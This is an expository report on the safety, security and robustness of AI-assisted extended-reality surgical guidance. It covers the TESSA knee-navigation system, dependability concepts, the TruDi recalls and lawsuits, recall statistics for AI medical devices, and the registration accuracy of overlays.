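# Security and robustness requirements for AI-driven extended-reality systems used in surgery

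## How AI and extended reality guide an operation, and what dependability means

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual reality, which replaces the user's view with a computer-generated scene, and augmented or mixed reality, which adds computer images to what the user already sees. Before an operation, surgeons can study a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy in a headset. During the operation, they can see a planned cut or a hidden vessel as an overlay, a computer image aligned with the patient's body or with live surgical video. In an AI-XR surgical system, AI models help to produce the plan or the guidance, often by identifying bone, organs and vessels in a scan.

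Extended reality (XR) is more mature for planning operations than for guiding them. In *Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery*, Zachmann, Haddawy and colleagues (2026) credit three-dimensional reconstructions of patients' scans with shorter operations and less blood loss, but they describe XR during operations as "still in its infancy". They attribute this to regulatory hurdles, technical limits and how little researchers have explored what XR could be useful for in the operating room.

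In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classified TESSA, a guidance system for knee surgery from the British device maker Smith+Nephew. The company announced the first US operations with it on December 2 (Smith+Nephew, 2026). TESSA covers every step from the AI model to the drill, so one patient's knee operation can illustrate the whole process.

### One knee, from scan to drill

The anterior cruciate ligament (ACL) is a band of tissue inside the knee that connects the thighbone, or femur, to the shinbone. Surgeons replace a torn ACL with a graft, which they pull through a tunnel in each bone. They work by arthroscopy, inserting a thin camera and slim instruments through small incisions and watching the camera's image on a screen. Ideally the graft sits exactly where the old ligament sat, but that spot varies from person to person and is easy to miss. Even with conventional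 guidance, the tunnel can end up 2 to 4 mm from the ideal position, according to *Marker-Less Navigation System for Anterior Cruciate Ligament Reconstruction*, a 2025 paper on a different guidance method. Smith+Nephew (2026) cites a review in which misplaced femoral tunnels made up 29% of the reasons for failed reconstructions.

So far, TESSA (Tracking Enabled Spatial Surgery Assistant) is only for that femoral tunnel. The order FDA (2026) issued on July 6 covers first-time ACL reconstructions in patients aged 18 or over. Barbella (2025) reported in the trade magazine *ODT* that Smith+Nephew had applied for 510(k) clearance, the route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA instead authorized TESSA through the de novo route, which is for devices with no such predecessor.

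The technology comes from Perceive3D, a spin-off from the University of Coimbra in Portugal that Smith+Nephew bought. Engineers and surgeons there described step by step how an early version works in *Video-based computer aided arthroscopy for patient specific reconstruction* (Raposo, Sousa and colleagues, 2018). The measurements below come from that paper and apply to a prototype that is eight years old, so the product may do better or worse.

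| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | The patient's knee | A stack of MRI or CT images |
| Segmentation | The images | A three-dimensional model of the bone |
| Planning | The bone model and the surgeon's choices | The intended position and direction of the tunnel |
| Registration | The bone model and points touched on the real bone | The alignment between scan and knee |
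| Tracking | Live video with markers in view | The position of bone and instruments in each frame |
| Display | Plan, alignment and tracked positions | An overlay on the video |
| Action | The overlay, the bare video and the surgeon's judgment | A hole in the bone |

The scan is the only step that doesn't use Smith+Nephew's technology. It records the anatomy at one moment, which is less of a problem here than elsewhere in surgery because bone, unlike the liver, keeps its shape between the scanner and the operating table. The FDA's order restricts TESSA to cases where the surgeon can use rigid bony structures as a reference.

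Segmentation means marking which parts of the images belong to which structure. Smith+Nephew does this with deep-learning models on Amazon's cloud servers, which turn the MRI or CT images into a model of the patient's bone. Its product page describes the modeling and segmentation as "supported by Smith+Nephew services", which leaves unclear whether an employee inspects each model before the surgeon gets it. A person comparing the outline with the scan would be the first barrier against a wrong outline.

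The surgeon then plans the tunnel on the model. TESSA uses the Bernard-Hertel grid, a standard way of locating the tunnel on a side view of the femur. The surgeon gives the tunnel's position as percentages of the bone's depth and height. The surgeon also watches the thickness of the back wall, the bone that will remain between the tunnel and the rear of the femur, because the drill can break through if the tunnel is too far back.

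So far, everything exists only in the coordinates of the scan. Registration aligns those coordinates with the knee on the table. To prepare for this in the prototype, the staff first film a checkerboard with the lens at three different rotation angles, so that the software can correct for the optics. They film in air, but the joint will be full of fluid during the operation, so the software multiplies the focal length by the ratio of the two refractive indices (about 1.33 for water). The surgeon then fixes a small screw-like marker to the bone. Its flat head carries a square pattern 4 mm wide, and a touch probe carries another pattern.

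From the four corners of a pattern in the video, the software can compute where that marker is and how it is turned relative to the camera. Call the result *C* for the bone marker and *T̂* for the probe. The position of the probe relative to the bone is then

*T* = *C*⁻¹ *T̂*

The marker is used so that this expression does not depend on the camera. The surgeon can therefore move the arthroscope, or remove it and reinsert it through another incision, without losing the alignment.

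Next the surgeon drags the probe's tip over the bone, which gives the software a set of curves in space. The software uses the position of each point and the direction of the curve there to find pairs of points that could match pairs on the surface of the bone model. Each possible match implies one rotation and one shift of the model. The software tests these candidates and chooses an alignment.

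Raposo and colleagues repeated the registration ten times on a dry knee model and four times on ex-vivo tissue, and compared where each registration placed a set of control points. The spread stayed below 0.9 mm on the dry model and below 2 mm on the tissue. These results are encouraging, but they measure how well the registrations agreed with each other. Each point's distance was measured from the average of the trials, not from an independently measured true position, so ten registrations that were all 3 mm off in the same direction would have had a spread of zero.

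Tracking repeats the marker calculation continuously. The prototype handled 60 high-definition frames per second with a latency of three frames, or 50 milliseconds. It used classical geometry, not a learned model, to find the square pattern, compute its position and perform the registration. If the product still works this way, it uses AI to determine the bone's shape and ordinary mathematics to determine where to draw it. These two parts will fail under different conditions, so they need different tests.

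The prototype overlaid the plan on the arthroscope's picture of the bone. It also showed a virtual view of the drill guide moving relative to the bone model. Smith+Nephew now puts the model on 4K video and gives live updates on the back wall's thickness.

Finally, the surgeon aligns a drill guide that carries its own marker, drills, and removes the marker fixed in the bone. In the published descriptions, the system never drills by itself. The surgeon can ignore the overlay at any time and use the video alone, as surgeons do without TESSA. A well-placed tunnel also does not guarantee a better clinical result. *Research progress on the application of mixed reality technology*, a 2026 review of guidance for this operation, reports that navigation often improves tunnel placement, but short-term clinical scores often do not differ significantly, particularly when the surgeon is experienced.

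Each step uses the previous result without checking it. If the segmentation makes the bone 2 mm too thick on one side, the registration will fit the touched points as closely as possible to the wrong surface, and the overlay will look no less sharp.

### Headsets, endoscopes and robots

TESSA draws its guidance on the video the surgeon is already watching. Other systems deliver guidance differently, and the delivery method determines which links the chain contains.

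Planning in virtual reality needs only the first three. The surgeon explores the model or rehearses on it away from the patient, so the software doesn't have to align it with a body. A wrong segmentation can still cause harm by leading to a wrong plan, but the surgeon has time to check it against the original scan.

A head-mounted display (a headset or glasses) can show the overlay directly on the patient. Kriechling, Loucas and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented reality through head-mounted display for navigation of baseplate component placement*, tested this on twelve cadaver shoulders. They took CT scans, planned in three dimensions where the base of an artificial joint should go, and used the headset to guide the placement of a wire in the bone. With such a display, the system has to track the wearer's head as well as the patient and the instruments, and it has to show depth correctly.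 Zachmann and colleagues explain that a simple semi-transparent overlay can seem to float above the operating field, even though the anatomy it depicts lies underneath. Developers have proposed many remedies but have validated most of them only on flat monitors.

Some headset guidance avoids the problem of misplaced images by showing numbers, although the numbers can still be wrong. For example, Healio's *Augmented reality surgical guidance aids total knee arthroplasty* (2023) describes a knee replacement system that lets the surgeon confirm the angles of a cut by holding a flat tracker against the freshly cut bone.

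Systems such as TESSA overlay guidance on endoscope video, so everyone looking at the screen sees the same picture regardless of where their eyes are. However, the same camera provides both the surgeon's view and the system's measurements. When the view clouds over, the surgeon can't see the bone and the system can't detect its markers. The 2025 marker-less system, which aligns the femur model with the video, avoids putting a screw in the bone, but its software depends more on the picture.

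In remote and robotic surgery, the surgeon may be at a console across the room or in another city. A headset or console can show the same overlays, but latency can now delay commands to the instrument as well as the picture. A late picture shows the surgeon an old position, and if the command is late too, the instrument is somewhere the surgeon does not expect. In milder forms, an expert watches from afar and advises, or a mixed-reality display accompanies a robot in the same room.

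### What is on the market, and how much of it is AI

FDA publishes a list of authorized devices on its page *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality in Medical Devices*. In April 2026 the list had 109 entries, the newest from October 21, 2025, so it did not yet include TESSA. Each entry is an authorization, so a product can appear more than once. Augmedics' xvision, a headset system for spine surgery, appears six times, and Pixee Medical's Knee+ appears five times. By FDA's product codes, 43 entries are orthopedic or spinal navigation systems, and another 35 are software for processing medical images, a category that includes most of the planning tools and viewers. Several entries are unrelated to surgery, including a headset treatment for lazy eye and a remote heart monitor.

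FDA notes that the list is also incomplete. Its staff find devices mainly from the summaries in authorization documents, so a device whose summary is not yet public is added only in a later update. The list is good evidence that a particular product exists, but it is unreliable for counting how many there are.

The list has no column for AI, but device names and product codes give some hints. Brainlab's Mixed Reality Viewer and Materialise's SurgiCase Viewer look like software for displaying images and models. The name of Surgalign's ARAI Surgical Navigation System, which FDA cleared in January 2022, seems to refer to both augmented reality and AI. Three entries, two versions of Ceevra's Reveal and Augmedit's LumiNE US, have a product code for automated image processing, which may or may not involve AI. A firm answer requires reading each device's own summary, and FDA warns that these summaries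 leave out most of what the manufacturer submitted.

FDA's order for TESSA, for example, describes a rigid frame, a calibrated guide and markers that the device tracks inside the joint. It requires tests of accuracy, latency and software but does not mention AI. Smith+Nephew's press release mentions the deep learning, but someone who read only the order would take TESSA for a purely optical navigation device.

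A viewer can show a liver in three dimensions only if a technician or an AI model in another product has already separated the liver from the rest of the scan. Any mistakes in this step, called segmentation, carry over into the display. It is therefore more useful to ask where in the chain a learned model is used than whether a system "uses AI" or "only displays images". In TESSA, according to public descriptions, a model is used for segmentation. In other designs, AI models also find anatomical landmarks for registration or track tissue through the video, and their mistakes can then move the overlay while the surgeon is cutting.

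### Dependability, and how it breaks down

*Can We Revitalize Interventional Healthcare with AI-XR Surgical Metaverses?* (Qayyum, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI-XR surgery can fulfill its promise only if the systems are dependable. The standard computer science reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". A surgeon's trust in a system that has never visibly failed does not by itself make the system dependable, because the trust must be justified.

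They divide dependability into five attributes, which translate easily to the knee:

- Availability is readiness for correct service. The bone model has arrived from the cloud by the time the patient is on the table.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service. The guidance lasts until the tunnel is finished.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings, and in surgery that has to include the patient.
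- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations. The plan on the screen is the plan the surgeon approved.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and changes, such as an update to the segmentation model that does not upset the registration.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that are used interchangeably in everyday language. A *fault* is the cause of an error. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *failure* is the event in which the service the user receives departs from correct service.

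Suppose developers trained a segmentation model on data that included very few knees with bony spurs. That gap in the data is a fault, and it can lie dormant through hundreds of ordinary patients. When the model then processes a knee with a large spur, it draws the edge of the bone 4 mm too far out. The wrong surface in the planning file is an error. If a technician notices and corrects it, no failure follows. If nobody does, and the overlay shows the surgeon a tunnel entrance in the wrong place, the system has failed, even if the surgeon distrusts the overlay and drills correctly by eye. What happens to the patient is a consequence of the failure, but it also depends on other factors.

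This vocabulary is useful because each stage offers a different chance to intervene. Better training data removes the fault, a check of the model against the scan catches the error, and an alert surgeon limits the damage from the failure.

Failures can also be divided into content failures, where the information is wrong, and timing failures, where it comes too early or too late. An overlay in the wrong place is a content failure, and one that trails behind a moving camera is a timing failure. For surgery, the most important distinction is probably whether the system detects and signals the failure. If the overlay vanishes with a warning when the marker goes out of view, the surgeon knows that some help has been lost, but if it stays on the screen in the wrong place, the surgeon gets no warning.

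The definition of the system should include everything from the arrival of the scan to the picture in front of the surgeon. FDA classified TESSA together with a tablet that controls the camera, the fluid pump and the navigation, by cable or wirelessly. The AI runs in a data center that belongs to neither the hospital nor Smith+Nephew. Leaving these parts out would treat a mistake in the cloud as someone else's responsibility, which does not help the patient.

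### Safe, secure and robust are different things

In the same taxonomy, security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system is secure if unauthorized people cannot read the scans, alter the plan or shut down the service. Security overlaps with dependability, and an attack goes through the same three stages as an accident, except that someone intends it. An intruder who changes a plan file introduces a fault, the changed plan is an error, and the displaced overlay is a failure. Attackers usually also need a vulnerability, a weakness already in the system that lets an external fault do harm.

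A system can be secure and still unsafe. Even if its connections are encrypted, its software is verified and nobody has broken in, an instrument can knock the marker on the bone halfway through the operation and turn it by 10 degrees. The software stores every coordinate relative to that marker, so the whole plan turns with it. A drilling point 20 mm from the marker shifts by about 3.5 mm, and the surgeon drills in the wrong place.

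Security can also fail without the operation going wrong. If a thief copies the patient's scans from the cloud, security has failed, but the tunnel still goes where it should. If an attacker blocks the cloud service the night before the operation, the hospital has a security incident, but the surgeon can operate the conventional way and the patient need not come to harm.

Robustness means keeping acceptable performance when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. Accuracy measured under test conditions may not carry over to others. For example, a system is accurate but not robust if it places the tunnel within 1 mm in clean, well-lit specimens but loses its markers or misjudges their angle once blood and bone dust cloud the fluid. This is a realistic worry for arthroscopy. CORDIS's *Augmented reality software kicks off a new phase in knee surgery*, a European Commission article on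 Perceive3D's earlier ACL system, lists fluid, debris, lighting artifacts and several instruments in view at once as a considerable challenge for guidance that relies on the image. Despite these challenges, surgeons assessed the system in post-mortem experiments.

An experiment by Raposo and colleagues shows how to test robustness by applying a specific disturbance on purpose and measuring its effect on the output. Surgeons rotate the arthroscope's lens as they work, which changes the optics and could make every measurement inaccurate. The team therefore filmed two markers exactly 10 mm apart, under fluid, for 500 frames while turning the lens through more than 140 degrees. They compared the computed position of one marker relative to the other with the known relative position, and the errors stayed low. The result holds for lens rotation, but the experiment did not test the effect of blood.

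The second definition given by Avižienis and colleagues allows a dependable system to fail, provided it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Before testing starts, someone therefore has to decide and record what is acceptable, for which kinds of fault and in what surroundings. For the femoral tunnel, one benchmark is conventional surgery, which sometimes misses by 2 to 4 mm. A guidance system that is usually more accurate could still be the worse choice if its rare misses are much larger and come without warning.

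## Why harm from surgical guidance is hard to reverse

A rare, large error matters more when nobody can undo the harm afterwards. Qayyum and colleagues argue that because surgical procedures are invasive, any harm the technology causes "cannot be reversed", and that mistakes in fields such as heart surgery can lead to lifelong complications or death. They conclude that the safety, security and robustness of AI-XR surgical systems "should be fool-proof".

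Some surgical harm is permanent, which justifies precautions that would be excessive elsewhere. But surgeons can repair much of the harm that surgery causes. No device is fool-proof, so a hospital that required guidance systems to be fool-proof would have to reject all of them, including any that make operations safer.

### Harm that surgeons can repair, and harm they can't

A surgeon who follows a misaligned overlay may put a screw into a vertebra at the wrong angle. If a scan reveals the mistake before the team closes the wound, the surgeon can usually take the screw out and place it again, though the patient loses a little bone and spends longer under anesthetic. If the mistake comes to light a month later, correcting it requires a second operation. If the screw has gone through a nerve, moving it won't restore the nerve.

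Some surgical errors can be repaired only by doing the patient further harm. Qayyum and colleagues give the example of an operation to repair the heart's mitral valve through small incisions between the ribs. Planning software proposes where to cut, and the surgeon can override it. If the incisions end up between the wrong ribs, the instruments may not reach the heart properly, and the surgeon may have to convert to open heart surgery. That means a much larger wound and a longer recovery, but the patient can still go home with a working valve. Similarly, if a ligament tunnel in the knee is misplaced, a surgeon can drill a new one, but the old hole leaves less sound bone to work with.

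Brain tissue that dies in a stroke does not grow back. Patients can regain some abilities as other parts of the brain take over, but many never recover fully. A cut optic nerve does not regrow either. Surgeons can sew together the ends of a cut nerve in the arm, and it may regrow over months, though often incompletely.

The same technical fault can cause reversible or irreversible harm. In November 2021 the device company Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments for TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the sinuses, because the instruments were incorrectly calibrated. The recall notice in RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists what could follow if the surgeon missed the error: a delay, reversible tissue damage, a leak of the fluid around the brain, or damage to the optic nerve or the carotid artery, which supplies the brain.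 Whether harm from a guidance error can be reversed therefore depends on where the instrument is and what the surgeon is about to do with it.

### How a small error becomes a permanent injury

An error of 3 mm in placing a ligament tunnel in the knee is within the range of conventional surgery. In the sphenoid sinus, behind the nose, the same error could reach the carotid artery, which runs along the sinus's side wall, in places behind less than a millimeter of bone.

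Innolitics, whose website reproduces FDA clearance documents, gives TruDi's accuracy specification as 2 mm root mean square (the square root of the average squared error). This figure describes typical errors and sets no upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large in all three directions, a system that only just met the specification would be off by more than 3.2 mm in one measurement out of twenty. TruDi did much better on the test bench, with an average error of 0.55 mm. That is still a large part of the margin where the bone is thinnest, and measurement is harder in a patient's head than on a bench.

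Guidance is also most useful where the surgeon can't see the anatomy, which is where the surgeon has the least independent information to check it against. Qayyum and colleagues hope that AI will track the phrenic nerve during heart surgery as the camera moves and zooms. This nerve drives the diaphragm, so damage to it can impair breathing. A wrong mark could be worse than none if the surgeon trusts it and doesn't look for the nerve. Hidden anatomy can also change after the scan. Qayyum and colleagues also point out that surgeons plan some heart operations from images of a heart full of blood, and that their measurements may no longer hold once the heart is empty.

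Harm is also harder to reverse when the injury goes unnoticed during surgery. A torn vessel that bleeds into view gets immediate attention, but a bruised artery may look normal while a clot forms inside it, and the stroke may come after the patient has left the operating room. By then the surgeon can no longer stop, look again and limit the damage.

Finally, some surgical steps cannot be undone. In the shoulder experiment by Kriechling and colleagues, the headset guided the placement of a thin wire in the bone. A surgeon who dislikes the wire's position can pull it out and try again, leaving a narrow hole. But a wider drill or reamer that follows the wire removes bone permanently. The best time to check the wire's position is therefore before drilling or reaming, since a later check can reveal a mistake but not prevent it.

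### Why "fool-proof" is the wrong standard

Surgeons also make mistakes without computer guidance, so guided surgery should be compared with the operation the patient would otherwise have had. If unaided surgeons caused a permanent injury in 10 of every 10,000 operations, and surgeons using a guidance system did so in 4, a hospital that rejected the system because of those 4 injuries would be accepting 6 more per 10,000 operations.

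Some of the 4 patients injured with guidance might not have been among the 10 injured without it, and the improved average is no comfort to them. This objection is not much of a reason to prefer 10 injuries to 4, but it is a good reason to investigate every such injury and to tell patients about the risk beforehand.

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and reduce the risks. When estimating severity, they commonly rank permanent impairment above an injury that treatment can correct. If a remaining risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer has to weigh it against the medical benefit. BioWorld (2026) reported in January that FDA endorses the standard but does not make it compulsory.

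Qayyum and colleagues come close to this position. They conclude that developers should put patient safety first and ensure that "the benefits outweigh the risks", which is possible even if the system is fallible. The sensible version of their argument is that precautions should increase with the harm they prevent, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much.

### What a check is worth

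Suppose that a check costs *c*, that the guidance is wrong with probability *p*, that the check catches a share *d* of the errors, and that an error that gets through causes an average loss *L*. Without the check, the expected loss per operation is *pL*. With it, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, plus the cost *c*. The check therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, hypothetically, that the check costs $100 in operating-room time, the guidance is wrong in one operation out of 200, and the check catches 80% of the errors. Then *p* × *d* is 0.004, and the check is worth its cost if the loss is above $25,000.

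| What happens if the error gets through | Loss *L* | Loss avoided per operation | Worth $100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon repositions a screw in the same operation | $2,000 | $8 | No |
| The surgeon converts to open surgery | $40,000 | $160 | Yes |
| The patient has a disabling stroke | $2,000,000 | $8,000 | Yes, 80 times over |

The guidance and the check are the same in every row, so only the difference in loss determines whether the check is a waste of time or an obvious precaution.

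The formula also shows when to stop adding checks. After one check, one operation in 1,000 still has an undetected error. When the possible loss is a stroke, a second check of the same quality avoids another $1,600 in expected loss per operation, and a third avoids $320. A fourth would cost $100 and avoid only $64. A hospital that reasoned this way would stop after three checks and accept an undetected error in one operation out of 25,000.

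This calculation holds only if each check catches 80% of the errors that earlier checks missed, which rarely happens in practice. Two people looking at the same sharp overlay will probably miss the same error. A check that uses different information, such as touching a known point on the bone with a tracked probe, is likely to catch more of these errors than a second person looking at the screen.

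The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly interrupts 2% of good operations at a cost of $1,000 each, its real cost is about $120. Some checks also carry medical risks. An extra CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, and any delay keeps the patient under anesthesia longer.

A hospital that decides how many checks to perform implicitly puts a price on a stroke, even if doing so explicitly is uncomfortable. Estimating *p* is the bigger practical difficulty, because for most systems in use nobody outside the manufacturer knows how often the guidance is wrong, and the manufacturer may not know either.

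### TruDi and the injuries after AI was added

The AI navigation system TruDi shows how hard it is to work out an error rate from public reports. TruDi uses an ordinary screen, not a headset. But like AI-XR systems, it relies on a scan aligned to the patient and on tracked instruments, and the surgeon acts on the resulting picture.

In 2021, Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. In the roughly three years before the change, FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to the Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). After the change, FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most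 of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were inside the patient's head. In one case, a surgeon punctured the base of the skull. In two others, the patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty in June 2022, a procedure in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, that the carotid artery was injured and that a clot formed. The stroke became apparent only after Ralph had left the hospital. More than a year later, Ralph still found it hard to walk without a brace. In May 2023, Donna Fernihough's carotid artery allegedly burst during an operation, and Fernihough had a stroke the same day. If the accounts are accurate, both patients suffered permanent harm or the risk of it, whether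 the injury was obvious at once or stayed hidden.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injuries.

Reports about TruDi rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, or from fewer than three a year to about 25. Reuters gives no figures for how many operations used TruDi in each period, so the rise doesn't show whether problems became more common per operation. Use would have had to grow about ninefold to explain the whole increase, which seems a lot, although more diligent reporting by surgeons and companies could also account for part of it. FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about one incident,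 and that they aren't enough on their own to assign blame. Among 1,401 reports about devices on FDA's list of AI products, Reuters found at least 115 that mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are also not independent evidence. This doesn't show that the surgeon was at fault, but it makes the effect of the device harder to separate from the effects of technique or of one hospital's equipment. The surgeon was a consultant to Acclarent and received more than $550,000 in fees from the company through 2024.

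Ralph's lawyers didn't know the cause either when they first went to court. Their petition named three possible causes: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring the patient's nerves, or a defect in the navigation device, particularly in its use of AI. They asked to question Acclarent under oath before deciding whether to sue, and a trial court agreed. A Texas appeals court overturned that order in June 2024. Justice Brian Walker (2024) wrote in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of early questioning outweighed the burden on the company. The ruling was about procedure and did not address whether AI contributed to the injury. Both lawsuits were still ongoing in February 2026.

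Fernihough claims in the suit that Acclarent set "as a goal only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. Reuters could not review the supporting material, which is under a protective order. Even if the claim is true, the figure is hard to interpret unless we know what Acclarent counted as accurate. A model that labels 80% of structures correctly is very different from one that places the instrument correctly 80% of the time.

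### A wrong position need not come from AI

According to Acclarent, TruDi uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The displayed position of an instrument's tip also depends on tracking and on calibration, which records where the tip is relative to the tracked part of the instrument. If the calibration is wrong, the tip appears in the wrong place even when the AI has labeled the anatomy correctly.

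Calibration problems have led to repeated recalls. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0825-2020* (2020) records that Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments in March 2019 because the system displayed their tips with the wrong orientation. That was two years before the company announced the AI features. The November 2021 recall also concerned calibration. RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) shows another calibration recall in July 2024, when Integra recalled 265 suction instruments.

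A September 2023 recall involved version 2.3.1 of the TruDi Navigation System's software, which showed the tips of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists a fluid leak, visual impairment and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences. FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI, so it is unclear whether AI contributed to the error. Acclarent told customers to stop using those curettes with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2.

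Adding the AI may have caused faults indirectly, because other parts of the software had to be rewritten to accommodate it. This is plausible, but the recall record neither supports it nor rules it out. To find out which part failed, an investigator would need the records of a particular operation, including the scan, alignment, tracked positions and software version.

### Recalls of AI devices, and an older record from robots

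*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research had found for all devices with 510(k) clearance.

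Manufacturers recalled about 3.4% of AI devices in their first year. The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one recall, so a single device could contribute many, and the recalled devices averaged three each. The US Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

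Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for another 44. A learned model could have caused some of these, but the categories do not separate model errors from sensor faults or ordinary software bugs. The 27 recalls for physical or biochemical hazards probably had little to do with AI. The study also covers AI devices of every kind, so it does not give an error rate for surgical guidance.

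Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. This is an association, and the researchers could see only validation that manufacturers had made public. Still, it fits the early timing of the recalls, because a device that nobody tests on patients before it goes on sale is first tested on them in routine care. A software update can then correct the device, but it cannot undo an injury.

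Surgical robots have an older and larger record of adverse events. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analyzed 10,624 reports that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013, before AI guidance was a significant part of such systems. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, but about three quarters described malfunctions. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into patients, instruments moved when they shouldn't have, and video failed. In 7.3% of the events, the surgical team switched to operating without the robot.

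Unlike the TruDi figures, this study's figures account for the estimated number of operations. The number of reports grew greatly as robot use spread, but reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 operations. Injuries, deaths and conversions together were about twice as common in heart, chest, head and neck operations as in gynecology and urology, where surgeons used robots most. Harder operations and sicker patients may explain much of that gap. Underreporting and missing detail affect these reports too, so the rates are better for comparing years and specialties than for estimating a patient's risk.

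## Placing the image on the patient

Injury reports rarely record how far off the guidance was. Researchers can measure the distance between where a system places an anatomical point and where the point really is, using physical models, cadavers and sometimes patients. This distance is called the target registration error. It depends on registration and tracking, how the display presents the overlay to the surgeon's eye, and whether the tissue has changed shape since the scan. If the AI model has also outlined the anatomy wrongly, that adds further error.

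### Aligning the scan with the body

Conventional navigation systems usually match points or surfaces. To match points, the surgeon touches several spots on the patient with a tracked pointer, and the software pairs each one with the same spot in the scan. The spots can be anatomical landmarks or markers that staff attached to the skin or bone before the scan. According to *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration*, a head has few usable landmarks, and they lie close together around the eyes, ears and nose. Adhesive markers can be farther apart, but they require an additional scan.

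The software then looks for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that minimize

(1/*N*) Σ |*q*ᵢ − (*R* *p*ᵢ + *t*)|²

where *p*ᵢ is the position of point *i* in the scan, *q*ᵢ is its measured position on the patient, and *N* is the number of points. A standard matrix calculation gives the best *R* and *t* directly.

Headsets also allow a cruder method: the wearer drags the virtual model by hand until it seems to cover the patient. In *SurgNavAR*, Thabit, Benmahdjoub and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to try both methods on models of a head and a torso. Point matching had a mean error of 2.8 mm on each model. Alignment by hand was off by 6.7 mm on the head and 8.3 mm on the torso, and it took two to three times as long.

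Surface matching uses many points measured on an exposed surface. The surgeon traces the surface with a pointer, or a depth camera captures the points all at once. The software pairs each point with the nearest point on the model, computes the best alignment, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Surface matching works best on surfaces with distinctive bumps and edges, because a smooth surface can slide along the model and still fit almost as well.

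Accuracy also depends on how much of the surface the camera can see. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Toward surface-based registration of a virtual preoperative cutting guide onto the mandible*, matched a 3D-printed jaw to its digital model with the depth camera of a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's headset. They measured the error at 30 points. The median was 4.05 mm with the whole jaw exposed, 6.10 mm with only the teeth and nearby surface in view, and 7.10 mm with the teeth alone, where the largest error was 12.05 mm. Yang and Wu note that printed cutting guides, the current standard, are off by around 4 mm, and conclude that the virtual guide could feasibly replace them. But the median error was close to 4 mm only when the whole jaw was exposed, and a surgeon who operates through the mouth sees mostly teeth.

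Other surface-matching results are better. *All-in-One Augmented Reality Guided Head and Neck Tumor Resection* (2026) reports a median error of 1.8 mm without markers and 1.7 mm with them, in a test on a silicone head and neck with only six participants. *Markerless Augmented Reality Registration for Surgical Guidance* (2025) tested a similar method during real operations and found median errors of 3.2 mm on feet, 4.3 mm on ears and 5.3 mm on lower legs.

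A third method is to scan the patient on the operating table. If the tracking system can locate the scanner, the software can compute the alignment without anyone touching landmarks. *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* reports a mean initial error of only 0.74 mm in epilepsy operations with overlays in a surgical microscope. The error can grow later because the brain can shift once the surgeon opens the skull. The method also requires a scanner in the operating room.

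### Following the patient, the instruments and the headset

In most conventional systems, an infrared camera in the room tracks reflective spheres on the patient and the instruments. A headset can instead use its own cameras to follow printed patterns or reflective markers. It also maps the room as the wearer moves and computes its position within that map, a technique called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM).

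Cameras on the headset move with the surgeon, so they usually have a clear view of whatever the surgeon is looking at, but the software must then account for their motion. To draw the overlay, it has to combine the headset's position in the room, the marker's position relative to the camera, and the anatomy's position relative to the marker. An error in any of these moves the image. For example, an error of 1 degree in a marker's angle displaces a point 100 mm away by about 1.7 mm. *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology* identifies this lever effect as a risk.

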